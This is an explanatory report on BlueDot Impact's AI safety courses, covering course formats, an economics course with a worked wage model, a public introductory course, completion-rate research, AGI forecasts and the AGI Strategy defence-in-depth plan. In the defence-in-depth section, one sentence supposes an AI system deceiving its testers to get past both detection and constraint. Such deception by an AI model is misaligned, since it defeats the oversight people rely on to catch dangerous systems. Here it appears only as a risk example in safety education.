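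Other trials concern officials who use AI in their own work. Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann, in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the same assistant with general training on technology and law, or the general training alone. Before the experiment, only about a quarter of the judges had ever used a language model, according to The Decoder. The Brazilian study also reports productivity gains in two government cases. Researchers can count the cases a court clears, but it is much harder to tell whether a ministry's position on AI treaties has improved. BlueDot's governance course is about questions of that kind.

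BlueDot could still have run a simpler version of the Pakistani trial. One round of the governance course drew more than 1,100 applications. BlueDot could have recorded which applicants already worked in government, held a lottery for places among those it thought equally suitable, and a year later asked both those who got places and those who didn't what they had worked on and where.

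## The five-day courses and the course for economists

For most of 2024, BlueDot Impact's courses lasted about three months, with eight weeks of study and then a project. BlueDot told applicants in a blog post, *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?*, to set aside at least five hours a week. In December it tried a much shorter course, Intro to Transformative AI, which ran from Monday to Friday.

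BlueDot offered 20 places, in groups of about six. Each group met by video for an hour on the Monday to get acquainted, then for an hour and a half every day to discuss the reading. In *Intro to Transformative AI* (2024), BlueDot Impact estimated that the course would take about 15 hours, or three a day, and said that people could fit this around a full-time job, with evening or weekend sessions if they needed them. But its timetable of reading, exercises and meetings adds up to 18.5 hours. Someone could apply on Thursday 28 November, hear back on the Friday and start on the Monday.

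### What a week leaves out

The short course involved about 15 hours of study, compared with at least 40 for the long one. It had no project, though BlueDot mentioned one as something people might do afterward. A week also leaves little time to think between sessions, and a participant who misses a day's reading has one evening to catch up. Staff looking for promising recruits see each participant for only a few hours and see none of their independent work.

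People have less time to drop out of a five-day course than a longer one. BlueDot gave a certificate only to those who attended all five sessions and did the required work, which is reasonable over five days but would be harsh over eight weeks. It did not publish attendance figures for the short course, so outsiders can't tell whether more people finished.

Intro to Transformative AI was open to people from any field and required no technical background. But BlueDot referred engineers who wanted to study alignment research to its alignment course, and government officials to its governance course. It also advised against the course for anyone looking for a broad overview of AI's effects on society. The remaining audience was people who worked in or near AI and had not studied its risks, people planning to move into such work, and people who were worried and wanted to do something about it.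 The one-week format suited those who could free up a few days but could not commit to three months.

BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*, a course for beginners, has five units: how AI systems work, what people are building and why, the promise of AI, its risks, and how to contribute to AI safety. The readings in *Unit 5* are nearly all career advice, including guides to jobs in technical safety and policy, and the 80,000 Hours job board. In *Unit 2*, an article on why transformative AI is "really, really hard to achieve" is optional, while the required readings include an essay that extrapolates from GPT-4 to AGI. A participant who did only the required readings would have read mostly one side of that argument.

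BlueDot put the cost at roughly £600 per participant, or £12,000 for a round of 20. It gave the same figure, in the same words, for a nine-week course with three times as many hours. If both figures are right, an hour of the short course cost £40 per participant and an hour of the long one £13. Advertising and selection cost about the same for a course of any length, which would bring the total costs closer together, but BlueDot may have copied the sentence from one page to the other. The size of the rounds mattered more for its plans, because training the 5,000 students it had hoped for in 2025 would have taken 250 rounds of 20.

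BlueDot soon ran five-day versions of other courses, including *AI Alignment Fast-Track* and the short-lived governance version. It was still taking applications for Intro to Transformative AI in April 2025. By 2026 the intensive week had become longer, and participants could finish quickly without settling for less content. AGI Strategy, for example, covers the same content in its intensive week as in its part-time version. BlueDot has kept experimenting with short formats, and in September 2026 it published an account of "Context Week", a four-day trial meant to help people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

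### A course for one profession

BlueDot used both lengths for economists. According to BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI*, the long version took nine weeks at about five hours a week. For five weeks, participants read for two to three hours and then met in groups of about six for a two-hour discussion. They spent the other four weeks on a project of their own, with weekly feedback. BlueDot Impact's *Economics of TAI Fast-Track* describes the short version, which lasted five days, had 20 places per round and left out the project. ("TAI" is transformative AI.)

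Applicants to the course for economists needed a background in economics, through a job, research or graduate study, and could come from a university, a government or a company. They did not need technical knowledge of AI. BlueDot had previously admitted people from many occupations to the same course, but this one was for a single profession. That made BlueDot's audience more varied without making the course larger or less selective.

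The course for economists was also a slightly different kind of recruitment. An engineer who moves into alignment usually has to change jobs, but an economist can start working on transformative AI by choosing a new research topic. BlueDot wanted participants to leave ready "to begin contributing to this emerging field", and offered to introduce them to recruiters if they agreed. It devoted nearly half of the nine weeks to a project for people who wanted to produce research, though a finance ministry official might have used the course as general education, to understand the forecasts she received.

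BlueDot Impact's *Economics of TAI* has five units. The first two cover today's AI systems and how they may improve, and the other three cover automation, explosive growth and distribution. In *Unit 1*, economists start with a beginner's guide to how AI learns, then read about RE-Bench, a test that compares AI agents with human experts at AI research and development. They also read a news report on the $500 billion AI investment that Donald Trump promoted in January 2025, so BlueDot was still choosing readings a few weeks before the first round in February.

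The economics is harder. In *Unit 3*, participants spend an hour and a half reading *The Race between Man and Machine*, a theoretical paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and two other texts. At that speed, even a trained economist would mostly read for the argument and skip the proofs. BlueDot Impact kept all three readings in the five-day version and cut only optional ones.

### What happens to wages

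The last unit, on distribution, includes *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which examines what happens to pay when machines can do most of the work. The paper divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In its model, people can do every task, while machines can do only the simpler ones at first and more as computing improves.

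A small version of the model, with 100 workers, 400 machines and ten equally important tasks, shows how this affects wages. A machine does as much as one worker on any task it can do. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, just as extra bricks do little for a builder who has no mortar. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one task can make up for another. If it is 0.5, total output is proportional to the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, a kind of average that is pulled toward the smallest values.

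Before machines can do any of the ten tasks, employers put ten workers on each. Output and the wage both start at 1. When machines can do five tasks, employers put 80 machines on each of those and move the workers to the other five, with 20 on each. The harmonic mean of 80 and 20 is 32, 3.2 times the original ten, so output rises to 3.2. The wage equals the extra output that one more worker would bring, and it rises to 2.56 because human work is now the scarce input.

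If *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the number of machines per worker (here 4), output per worker is Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²) and the wage is w = (Y × (1 − a))². These formulas hold until machines can do eight of the ten tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
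| 4 of 10 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 5 of 10 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 6 of 10 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 7 of 10 | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10 of 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

The wage peaks at about 2.6, when machines can do between five and six tasks, and then falls by more than 60%. At eight tasks, there are 50 machines on each task they can do and 50 workers on each of the other two. Human work is no longer scarce, so one more worker adds exactly as much output as one more machine and earns the same. The economy produces five times what it did at the start, but workers earn only what they did then, even though two tasks still need people. Output and wages stay the same if machines take over the last two tasks.

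Adding machines can reverse the fall in wages. When machines can do eight of the ten tasks, doubling their number from 400 to 800 raises the wage to 2.78, because workers are scarce again on the remaining two. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do all ten tasks, however, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

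These numbers come from a deliberately simple case, but Korinek and Suh find the same rise and fall in general when the amounts of labour and capital are fixed. They also simulate four scenarios in which people save and build more machines. If machines take over a constant fraction of tasks in each period and some tasks always remain for people, wages and output both rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to ten times faster and wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI takes over many tasks in a burst but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then recover as the stock of machines catches up.

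Much therefore depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Korinek and Suh argue that the human brain has finite computing power, which suggests a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Society could still reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, and enough of these could keep wages growing. Another reason for hope, which Acemoglu and Restrepo stress, is that technology has repeatedly created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer defines a goal, writes, reads and judges the result, all of which people did before generative AI. If so, a new occupation protects wages only while it includes something machines cannot do. Economists who believe that innovation creates new tasks faster than machines learn the old ones will reject the pessimistic simulations on this point.

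The basic model also has a single household that both works and owns the machines, so its income rises fivefold while its wage returns to its starting level. Most real workers own little capital. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) warns that AGI may significantly reduce the average worker's income. When he and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, automation can keep raising the pay of a shrinking group of "superstar" workers while devaluing everyone else's labour.

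Output in the table stops at 5 because the number of machines is fixed. If machines can do every task, including building more machines, output can grow as fast as the number of machines. The previous unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, covers this case. Its readings include *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The review gives three reasons why it might: a workforce of AI systems could grow very quickly, output might more than double when both capital and this workforce double, and automating many tasks within a short time would itself cause a jump in output. It weighs these against nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of aligning AI systems. Both papers gave economists arguments they could dispute using methods they already knew, which a general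 course on AI risk could not have offered.

### Two other courses on the subject

Stanford University taught the same subject to a narrower group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes a two-week summer course in August 2025 with 48 students, of whom 32 were taking or about to start a PhD in economics. Another 13 worked in research at universities or think tanks, and the rest were a computer science PhD student and two undergraduates. There were two lectures a day on weekdays, and Phil Trammell, an economist at the lab, gave most of them. Three more lectures on the opening weekend reviewed basic economics. In total, students had about 34 hours of teaching, compared with ten hours of live discussion in the study phase of BlueDot's long course.

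Asked whether the two courses were connected, Trammell said they were not, though he had spoken to BlueDot about the content of its course. He described BlueDot's course as remote, based mainly on reading and discussion, and meant to be somewhat more accessible. His own was in person, consisted mainly of lectures, and was mainly for graduate students in economics. Besides wages and growth, its lectures covered AI safety, AI governance, and the trade-off between economic growth and the risk of human extinction.

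His students later asked for a session on AI itself to match the opening review of economics. BlueDot had spent two of its five units on AI. The students also wanted a clearer link between the effects of AI that economists can measure today and the models of what advanced AI might do. Someone working through Korinek and Suh's simulations might have the same complaint. Stanford did not run the course in summer 2026, but the lecture recordings, slides and exercises are free online. BlueDot lists the course as optional reading in *Unit 5*, on distribution.

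Anton Korinek, who built the wage model with Suh, teaches an open online course on the economics of AI. According to GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course*, the first of its six modules requires only a background in some social science, and the other five are for advanced undergraduates and graduates in economics. The course is free on Coursera, an online teaching platform, thanks to a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. Coursera's *Economics of AI* lists topics from information theory to unemployment and a possible "growth singularity", and many of them overlap with BlueDot's syllabus.

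Korinek's course could reach far more people than the other two, because it needs no selection or live teaching. But it doesn't provide the group of fellow economists or the feedback on research ideas that BlueDot's long version added. *Introducing a new course on the economics of AI*, Korinek's announcement to the effective altruism community, presented economics as a way to work out how to intervene in society to improve it. Although the course was open to anyone, he hoped to attract people who would work on the problem.

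### What became of the economics course

BlueDot confirmed dates for only one round of the nine-week course, in February 2025, and said it would probably run more. The five-day version had 20 places "for each course", which implies that BlueDot planned several, but it did not publish how many rounds it ran or how many people graduated from either version. One full round of each would have taught a few dozen people, a tiny fraction of the thousands BlueDot trained over those two years.

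The research is just as hard to trace. BlueDot told applicants that top projects from its courses had led to jobs at leading AI companies or had directly influenced government policy, but since the economics course was new, those projects must have come from other courses. From 25 to 27 April 2025, about when the February round was due to finish, BlueDot held a follow-up with Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety. Apart Research's *Economics of Transformative AI Hackathon* (2025) invited all economists with strong analytical backgrounds, whether or not they had taken the course. Participants were to develop questions beforehand and work on them together over the weekend, and the best could get further support through a fellowship. One group met in London, as Apart Research's *London* (2025) announced. Because people who had not taken the course could join,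 even a good paper from the weekend would not show what BlueDot's teaching had achieved.

By July 2026, BlueDot Impact's list of courses no longer included Intro to Transformative AI or either economics course. The four cohort courses it offered that November did not include the economics course either, although the page for the five-day version was still online with an invitation to apply. BlueDot has not explained why it stopped promoting the course. Demand may have been low, or the change may have followed from its decision to rebuild its teaching around a common starting course.

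The course once admitted only economists. Its syllabus is still available, and anyone with a free account can now work through it alone and receive a certificate. However, they have no group or facilitator to ask if they get stuck on the wage model. In the closing exercise, BlueDot Impact tells people to share their reflections with their networks, since these "aren't going to achieve much sitting in an exercise box", and then directs them to its programmes for contributing to AI safety.

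## The Future of AI course for the general public

BlueDot Impact designed The Future of AI for everyone, unlike its economics course, which was for one profession. The course opened in 2025 as the starter level of BlueDot Impact's new three-level plan. It is free, and anyone can start immediately. BlueDot first said the course took two hours and later said 90 minutes, but did not say whether it had cut anything.

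BlueDot Impact aims the Future of AI course at people who read the news and wonder what AI means for their life, their community and the world. It tells visitors that anyone who can use a web browser can take the course. For its cohort courses, by contrast, it wanted people "willing to take a leap", for example by starting an organisation or changing career.

### Four units in 90 minutes

BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI* course has 17 lessons in four units and takes 90 minutes, so each lesson gets a little over five minutes. The first unit covers what AI can already do, how quickly it is improving, and the move from tools to agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. Learners watch videos, try out AI systems in the browser, complete exercises, and respond to reflection prompts. Trying a system is a good way to find out what it can do, but most people will try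 each one only once or twice, which is too few times to learn how often it fails.

The second unit covers what AGI is, how companies are trying to build it, and the money they are betting on it. To show how researchers measure progress, BlueDot uses Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that in the current version, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to cope with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimated that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. When Epoch AI described the test, even the top models earned only a small fraction of that.

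Vending-Bench suits beginners because everyone understands a shop that makes or loses money. Unlike short exam questions, it also tests whether an agent can keep to a plan over a long period. But success at one simulated business would not show that a system could do the work of a nurse or a lawyer, so the benchmark measures progress towards AGI only loosely.

The third unit has one lesson on the benefits of AGI and four on its risks: an overview, then terrorism, authoritarianism and loss of control. The other two lessons cover why AGI matters and a summary. None of the 17 lesson titles mentions jobs, discrimination or scams, though these may come up within a lesson. When the course launched, BlueDot promised in *The Future of AI Course*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, to explain how AI would affect "your work and daily life". The choice of risks fits what Jones told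 BlueDot's participants in 2024, that enough people already work on present-day harms. That is a sound reason for a researcher to choose one problem over another, but it doesn't help a shop assistant who wants to know whether her job is safe.

One of the three lessons in the last unit, "What can I do?", is called "How our courses work". Most people who finish the course will not change careers, but they can vote, question their employers, and better judge headlines about AI. At least in its lesson titles, the unit gives more prominence to taking another BlueDot course than to these actions.

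### Programmers and effective altruists

BlueDot advertised its public course in some places the general public rarely visits, including an effective altruism website. The listing there classed the course under skill-building and "career capital", the skills and contacts that help people do good through their work. Readers of that website are more likely than most people to have already encountered the arguments about AI risk.

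Soon after the launch, people could join an online community for the course. According to BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch*, attendees of its opening event had to have finished The Future of AI or been accepted onto another BlueDot course, such as the alignment course. People who completed the two-hour course could therefore attend without going through a selection process. This gives BlueDot, which looks for promising people, an easy way to meet newcomers who are keen enough to come back.

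BlueDot Impact also put up a copy of the course page at an address ending in "fireship". Fireship is a YouTube channel about programming, with 4.1 million followers according to LunarCrush, which tracks social media. Brilliant, an online learning company, gives the channel's viewers a discount through an address with the same ending, so BlueDot probably paid for advertising there too. BlueDot had long sought software engineers for its alignment course, yet it hardly changed the page's text for them and still assured visitors that they needed no technical knowledge.

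The copy may explain why BlueDot's alumni count rose from 7,000 to 10,000 between April and June 2026. The top of the page gave more than 8,000 alumni, while a passage further down still gave 6,000, so the page was probably online during the rise. If BlueDot counted people who finished the short course, the 3,000 new alumni could all have come from fewer than one in a thousand of Fireship's followers. This is a guess, and BlueDot describes the 10,000 as alumni of its cohort courses, which is evidence against it.

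BlueDot has published no enrolment or completion figures for the course that would settle the matter. It probably has some of the data, because it saves learners' progress. It also asks visitors to the newest version of the page to accept optional cookies that measure advertising and "link visits to applications". BlueDot may be able to follow people who accept them from an advertisement to the free course and on to an application. This would show how well the course recruits, but not what the other learners got from it.

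### How many people finish

Research on massive open online courses gives some idea of what BlueDot's figures might look like. *Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (Jordan, 2015) collected data on 221 courses. The share of enrolled students who finished ranged from 0.7% to 52.1%, with a median of 12.6%. Longer courses had lower completion rates.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed all the courses that Harvard and MIT ran on the online platform edX from 2012 to 2018, which had 12.7 million registrations. About half of the people who registered never opened the course materials. In the last year of the data, only about 3% finished, no better than in earlier years, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a verified certificate. The difference is probably mostly because the people who paid already meant to finish, rather than because paying made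 them more diligent.

BlueDot's course should do better than these, since it takes an evening rather than several weeks and visitors can start immediately. But the easy start also makes it easy to abandon, because nobody has paid, applied or promised a group to turn up. At Jordan's median completion rate, about 24,000 people would have had to start the course for 3,000 to finish. If half of them finished, 6,000 would have had to start.

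Reminders and encouragement seem to help only a little. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reports randomised experiments with about a quarter of a million students on 250 MOOCs. A short writing exercise in which students planned when and how they would study made them more active in the first few weeks, but no more likely to finish. Asking students to write about how the course related to their values raised completion in poorer countries, but only in courses where students from those countries had been lagging behind.

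A free course also does not reach everyone equally. *The MOOC Phenomenon* (Christensen et al., 2013) surveyed almost 35,000 people who had taken the University of Pennsylvania's courses on Coursera, and about 83% already had a two-year or four-year degree. The survey is old and covers one university, but a course in English about the future of AI, advertised to programmers and effective altruists, is unlikely to attract a more typical audience.

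Completion figures can also overstate the success of training. In Britain, people had completed 1,001,147 AI training courses by January 2026, according to the government's explainer *AI Skills Boost*, which relies on data from companies in its training programme. A worker who completed five courses counts five times in that total. The total also excludes people who gave up, and does not measure whether those who finished can do anything new.

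### What a short course can change

People who stay with an open course can learn a good deal. Colvin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in an Introductory Physics MOOC*, gave students the same 13 questions before and after an MIT mechanics course. The students improved slightly more than is typical in a traditional lecture course, but clearly less than in classes built around discussion and problem-solving. Students with little preparation in physics and mathematics improved as much as the others. This is encouraging for courses without entry requirements, but the result applies only to people who kept going for weeks. Physics questions also have agreed answers, unlike many questions in AI safety.

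What someone has learned about the future of AI is harder to test. A quiz could check whether learners know what an agent is, but it could not grade their views on when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. The best evidence that brief teaching changes views of AI is still the Pakistani experiment, in which workshops and activism shifted officials' attitudes and spending toward whatever view they had heard. Those officials were trained as part of their work, and people taking a course alone online may be less easily swayed. But if a public course has a similar effect, it matters a lot whether its picture of the future is balanced.

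### The forecast on the course page

For much of 2026, BlueDot Impact displayed a forecast on the course page that it attributed to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic: "AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027." The wording closely matches a January 2025 headline in Ars Technica, a technology news site, which put only "almost all humans at almost everything" in quotation marks. In the interview behind the headline, Amodei said he did not know whether it would happen by 2027, and that it could plausibly take longer, though probably not much longer.

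Many forecasters expect to wait longer than that. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, well over a thousand people have predicted when two weaker or differently defined kinds of general AI will arrive. The table shows the forecasts as of mid-2026.

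| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as BlueDot quotes him | AI surpasses almost all humans at almost everything | Could be shortly after 2027 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

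The dates differ partly because the definitions differ. A system could beat most people at most tasks long before it beat top professionals in every office job. The last two dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median year gives a roughly 40% chance that AGI exists by 2050. The experts' dates may well be too late. In another 2026 publication, the Forecasting Research Institute itself said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

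BlueDot has reasons to lead with the early date. The course lasts only 90 minutes, and a newcomer who hears "somewhere between 2028 and 2050, or never" may put off thinking about it. The early date also comes from someone with unusual access to the technology. Even if the forecast were 2050, the subject would still matter, since a learner who is 25 now would be 49 then. BlueDot may also present a wider range in the course's unit on AGI.

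But Amodei runs a company whose value depends on people believing that very capable AI is close, and a beginner has no way to allow for that. If 2028 passes without the change, learners who remember the quotation may also discount what BlueDot taught them about risk. The course could give the range of expert views in one sentence, and general learners need it for decisions such as whether to retrain or which degree to choose. BlueDot gives people who finish the course a certificate "showing you understand AI's current capabilities and future trajectory", so they should at least know that experts disagree about that trajectory by more than twenty years.

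By December 2026 BlueDot Impact had added two more quotations alongside Amodei's. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis compares the seriousness of AI's risks to that of climate change, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warns that the window for guiding the technology is narrowing. The additions broaden the range of speakers, but neither gives a later date than Amodei's or a reason for doubt.

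BlueDot could easily test how much the choice matters by showing half of new visitors the current quotations and the other half a sentence giving the range of forecasts. At the end, it could ask both groups when they expect AGI and whether they intend to do anything about it. If the second group finished the course and applied for cohort courses as often as the first, BlueDot could show the range without losing participants or applicants.

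### Bristol's course for the public

In 2026 the University of Bristol made a course for much the same audience, though it had no research field to recruit for. According to the university's *Free distance learning course demystifies the world of AI*, AI Fundamentals takes about 12 hours over four weeks, eight times as long as BlueDot's course. It is free and self-paced, offers a certificate, and involves no coding or mathematics. Seth Bullock, who has taught AI since 1994, leads it with Genevieve Liveley, an expert on the risks of new technologies. Researchers from medicine, law, philosophy, chemistry and other subjects contribute.

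Bristol's learners study AI in business, science, education, the workplace and the home, with special attention to AI safety, bias, sustainability and environmental impact. AI safety is one concern among several, whereas BlueDot organises its unit on risk around catastrophes. The university's description does not mention AGI. Someone who took only Bristol's course might therefore know more about how AI affects a hospital or an office and less about why some researchers fear losing control of it.

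Bullock says there is "no expectation" that everyone who enrols will want to become an AI developer. He hopes they will be able to think critically about AI, whether they are excited or worried about it. *What are the possible Futures of AI?*, from the educational video maker Crash Course, introduces a series that covers much of the same ground as BlueDot's course, including how powerful AI could become and how it might cause harm. The series also covers AI's effects on workers and the environment. Crash Course promises that it "will never tell you what to think".

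Bristol has interests of its own, including attracting students. It mentions its award as AI University of the Year and its supercomputer, and recommends the course to prospective undergraduates. The University of Bristol's *Open online courses* lists the course alongside others on global citizenship, enterprise and sustainability, which Bristol students can take towards an employability award. But hoping to attract students gives Bristol little reason to prefer one view of when AGI will arrive.

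Getting people interested in AI risk doesn't require asking them to change careers. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, released a free self-paced course in which newcomers imagine hopeful futures with AI. Announcing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, elteerkers wrote that the aim was to "broaden the base" of people who think about where AI is heading, especially those outside technical fields.

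Bristol received £50,000 from alumni for its course, as well as money from a national research centre. At the £600 per participant that BlueDot reported for its five-day course, the alumni money would have paid for 83 people. A self-paced course like Bristol's can teach any number of people for little more than the cost of making it, which is presumably why BlueDot chose that format for its own public course.

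If Jordan's pattern holds, Bristol's course will lose some learners because it is longer. But suppose 100 people enrol in each course, and only 12.6% finish Bristol's while everyone finishes BlueDot's. The finishers would study for about the same total time, 151 hours at Bristol and 150 at BlueDot. Bristol's hours would go to about a dozen persistent people, who probably have degrees already, judging by the evidence about MOOCs, while BlueDot's would give 100 people a brief first look.

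## The AGI Strategy course, first for leaders and then for all beginners

In 2025, BlueDot Impact planned AGI Strategy as one of four courses a level above The Future of AI. It intended the course for "leaders and entrepreneurs navigating the path to beneficial AI", and expected policymakers and engineers to take other courses at the same level. A year later, it was advising people to take AGI Strategy before any of the others.

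### Five layers of defence

BlueDot interviewed about 50 experts after OpenAI announced o3, and they did not agree on a strategy. They discussed how soon AI could pose major risks, what it would cost to keep such systems under control, how fast dangerous capabilities would spread, whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted. Experts who worried most about bad actors suggested that governments control the training and release of powerful AI, while those who worried most about a concentration of power suggested letting many organisations train it and preparing society to cope with attacks.

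BlueDot adopted defence in depth rather than choosing between them. Safety engineers often illustrate this approach with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the next one usually covers them. The table lists BlueDot's five layers for AI, with its examples of the work and workers each layer needs.

| Layer | Examples of the work | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the training of dangerous models | Treaties, national regulation, control over AI chips | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
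| Detect dangerous capabilities and actions | Testing and auditing models, studying their inner workings | Interpretability researchers, capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain dangerous actions | Alignment, defences against users who try to bypass a model's rules | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) |
| Withstand dangerous actions | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
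| Adapt to the age of AGI | Economic reform, new forms of government | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

If each of the five layers stops 80% of the dangers that reach it, one layer lets through one danger in five, and all five together let through one in 3,125, provided they fail independently. But if something defeats all five at once in one case out of 100, the combined defence fails in slightly more than 1% of cases, over 30 times as often, and improving a single layer hardly helps. An AI system that could deceive its testers might get past two layers, because it would escape detection and could also resist the techniques meant to constrain it. Competition could also weaken several layers if companies in a hurry cut corners on testing and security.

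The layers can also conflict. If a single authority decides who may train powerful models, terrorists will find it harder to build one, but that authority gains the concentrated power that some of the experts feared. BlueDot expected people to "disagree fiercely" about which models were dangerous enough to stop, and warned against being too heavy-handed. It argued, though, that people should debate how thick to make each layer, not whether to have it. But someone who favours fully decentralised training would want to remove the first layer entirely.

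To staff these layers, BlueDot planned two levels of courses above The Future of AI. The first level had AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Technical AI Safety and Defensive Engineering, and the second was to have intensive programmes on specific problems. BlueDot runs four courses today, with Biosecurity instead of Defensive Engineering, which was for people who build resilient infrastructure and emergency systems.

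### What participants study

AGI Strategy has five units, and BlueDot Impact asked for three hours of preparation for each, or 15 hours in total. By BlueDot's own lesson estimates, published in the spring of 2026, the required lessons take slightly less time, between 12 hours 20 minutes and 13 hours, depending on a choice in the third unit.

The first unit was about the race to AGI. Participants described the future they wanted, then studied why companies and governments might fail to reach it even if most of them wanted the same thing. For example, two companies might both want to test a new model for six months. If only one waits, the other takes its customers, so each has a reason to release early whatever its rival does, and both end up testing less than they wanted to. BlueDot Impact assigned an article arguing that it is practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically, another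 on how to keep the competition for AI stable, and an essay seeking a "dynamist vision" for safe superhuman AI, one that leaves room for many people to experiment.

The second unit, on what drives progress in AI, was the longest, at nearly three hours. It began with computing power, data, algorithms and the rising cost of training models. Participants then spent over an hour on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the research further, and even longer on whether this would happen. BlueDot Impact required three readings on why experts disagree. One covered the common ground between *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to change society gradually over decades.

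The required reading explained why people disagree, which was fairer to sceptics than BlueDot's five-day course of 2024, where the article on the difficulty of transformative AI was optional. But "The case for multi-decade AI timelines" and "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" were still optional, so participants who did only the required reading did not follow a sceptic's full argument.

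In the third unit, on pathways to harm, everyone read about several threats, then chose one to study closely: a concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics, or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The main method was the kill chain, a term from military planning. EA Geneva's *Preparing for Advanced AI*, an announcement of a local version of the course, describes it as a step-by-step story of how AI's capabilities could harm humanity. For a deliberate pandemic, someone has to decide to cause one, get help with the biology, obtain the materials, produce a pathogen and release it, and the disease has to spread before anyone responds. Writing out the steps is useful because a defender may need to block only one. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying.

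The method fits gradual disempowerment less well, because people would slowly lose influence as AI took over more work and decisions, with no attacker and perhaps no single step that anyone could block. BlueDot Impact assigned three readings to participants who chose this threat, and its own current or former staff co-wrote two of them. Luke Drago, a former BlueDot governance specialist, co-wrote the first, *The Intelligence Curse*, and Dewi Erwan co-wrote the second, a summary of the main research paper.

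The fourth unit, "Defence in Depth", covered only three of the plan's five layers. Participants spent 50 minutes on constraining AI systems and 30 minutes each on preventing dangerous training and withstanding attacks. The Detect layer had no lesson, although the optional readings on Constrain included an explainer on safety tests and an introduction to interpretability. There was also no lesson on Adapt, the layer closest to the concerns of people outside the field, such as how they will earn a living.

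The required reading on prevention took half an hour, which is short for such a large subject and hardly enough to form a view on the two approaches it covered. BlueDot Impact assigned an open letter calling for an international AI treaty and "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* in which a former OpenAI researcher predicts that the US government will take charge of developing AGI. Under the treaty, countries would restrain themselves together, while the national project would help one country develop AGI first.

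Participants spent the last unit on their own plans. BlueDot Impact allowed 35 minutes for choosing a focus, an hour for studying it and 70 minutes for writing a plan, for which Erwan had made a template. A one-page summary and up to two hours of advice were optional. The unit took up over a fifth of the required study time, more than the unit on defences.

A plan could be about anything, including a participant's present job, but BlueDot's follow-on project, *Personal Theory of Impact*, assumes a bigger change. It invites people who have finished the course to spend at least 20 hours over two weeks reading, talking to people in the field and trying out the work, and then to write one or two pages on what they would do with six months of full-time work. A hospital manager who wanted to use the course for a few hours a month would have to adapt the exercise herself.

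### The revised syllabus

BlueDot revised the syllabus between spring and September 2026. It kept the same number of units and changed the third and fourth most.

| Unit | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagining a better future; steering the race to AGI | What is at stake; competition and coordination; the Hugging Face incident |
| 2 | Technical trends; intelligence explosion; whether progress will accelerate | What drives progress; what more capable systems can do; how progress could accelerate |
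| 3 | One of four threats, chosen by the participant | Loss of control; authoritarianism; biological misuse |
| 4 | Three layers of defence | The technical challenge; the transition; pacing and other strategies; objections |
| 5 | Choosing a focus and making a plan | Choosing a focus and making a plan |

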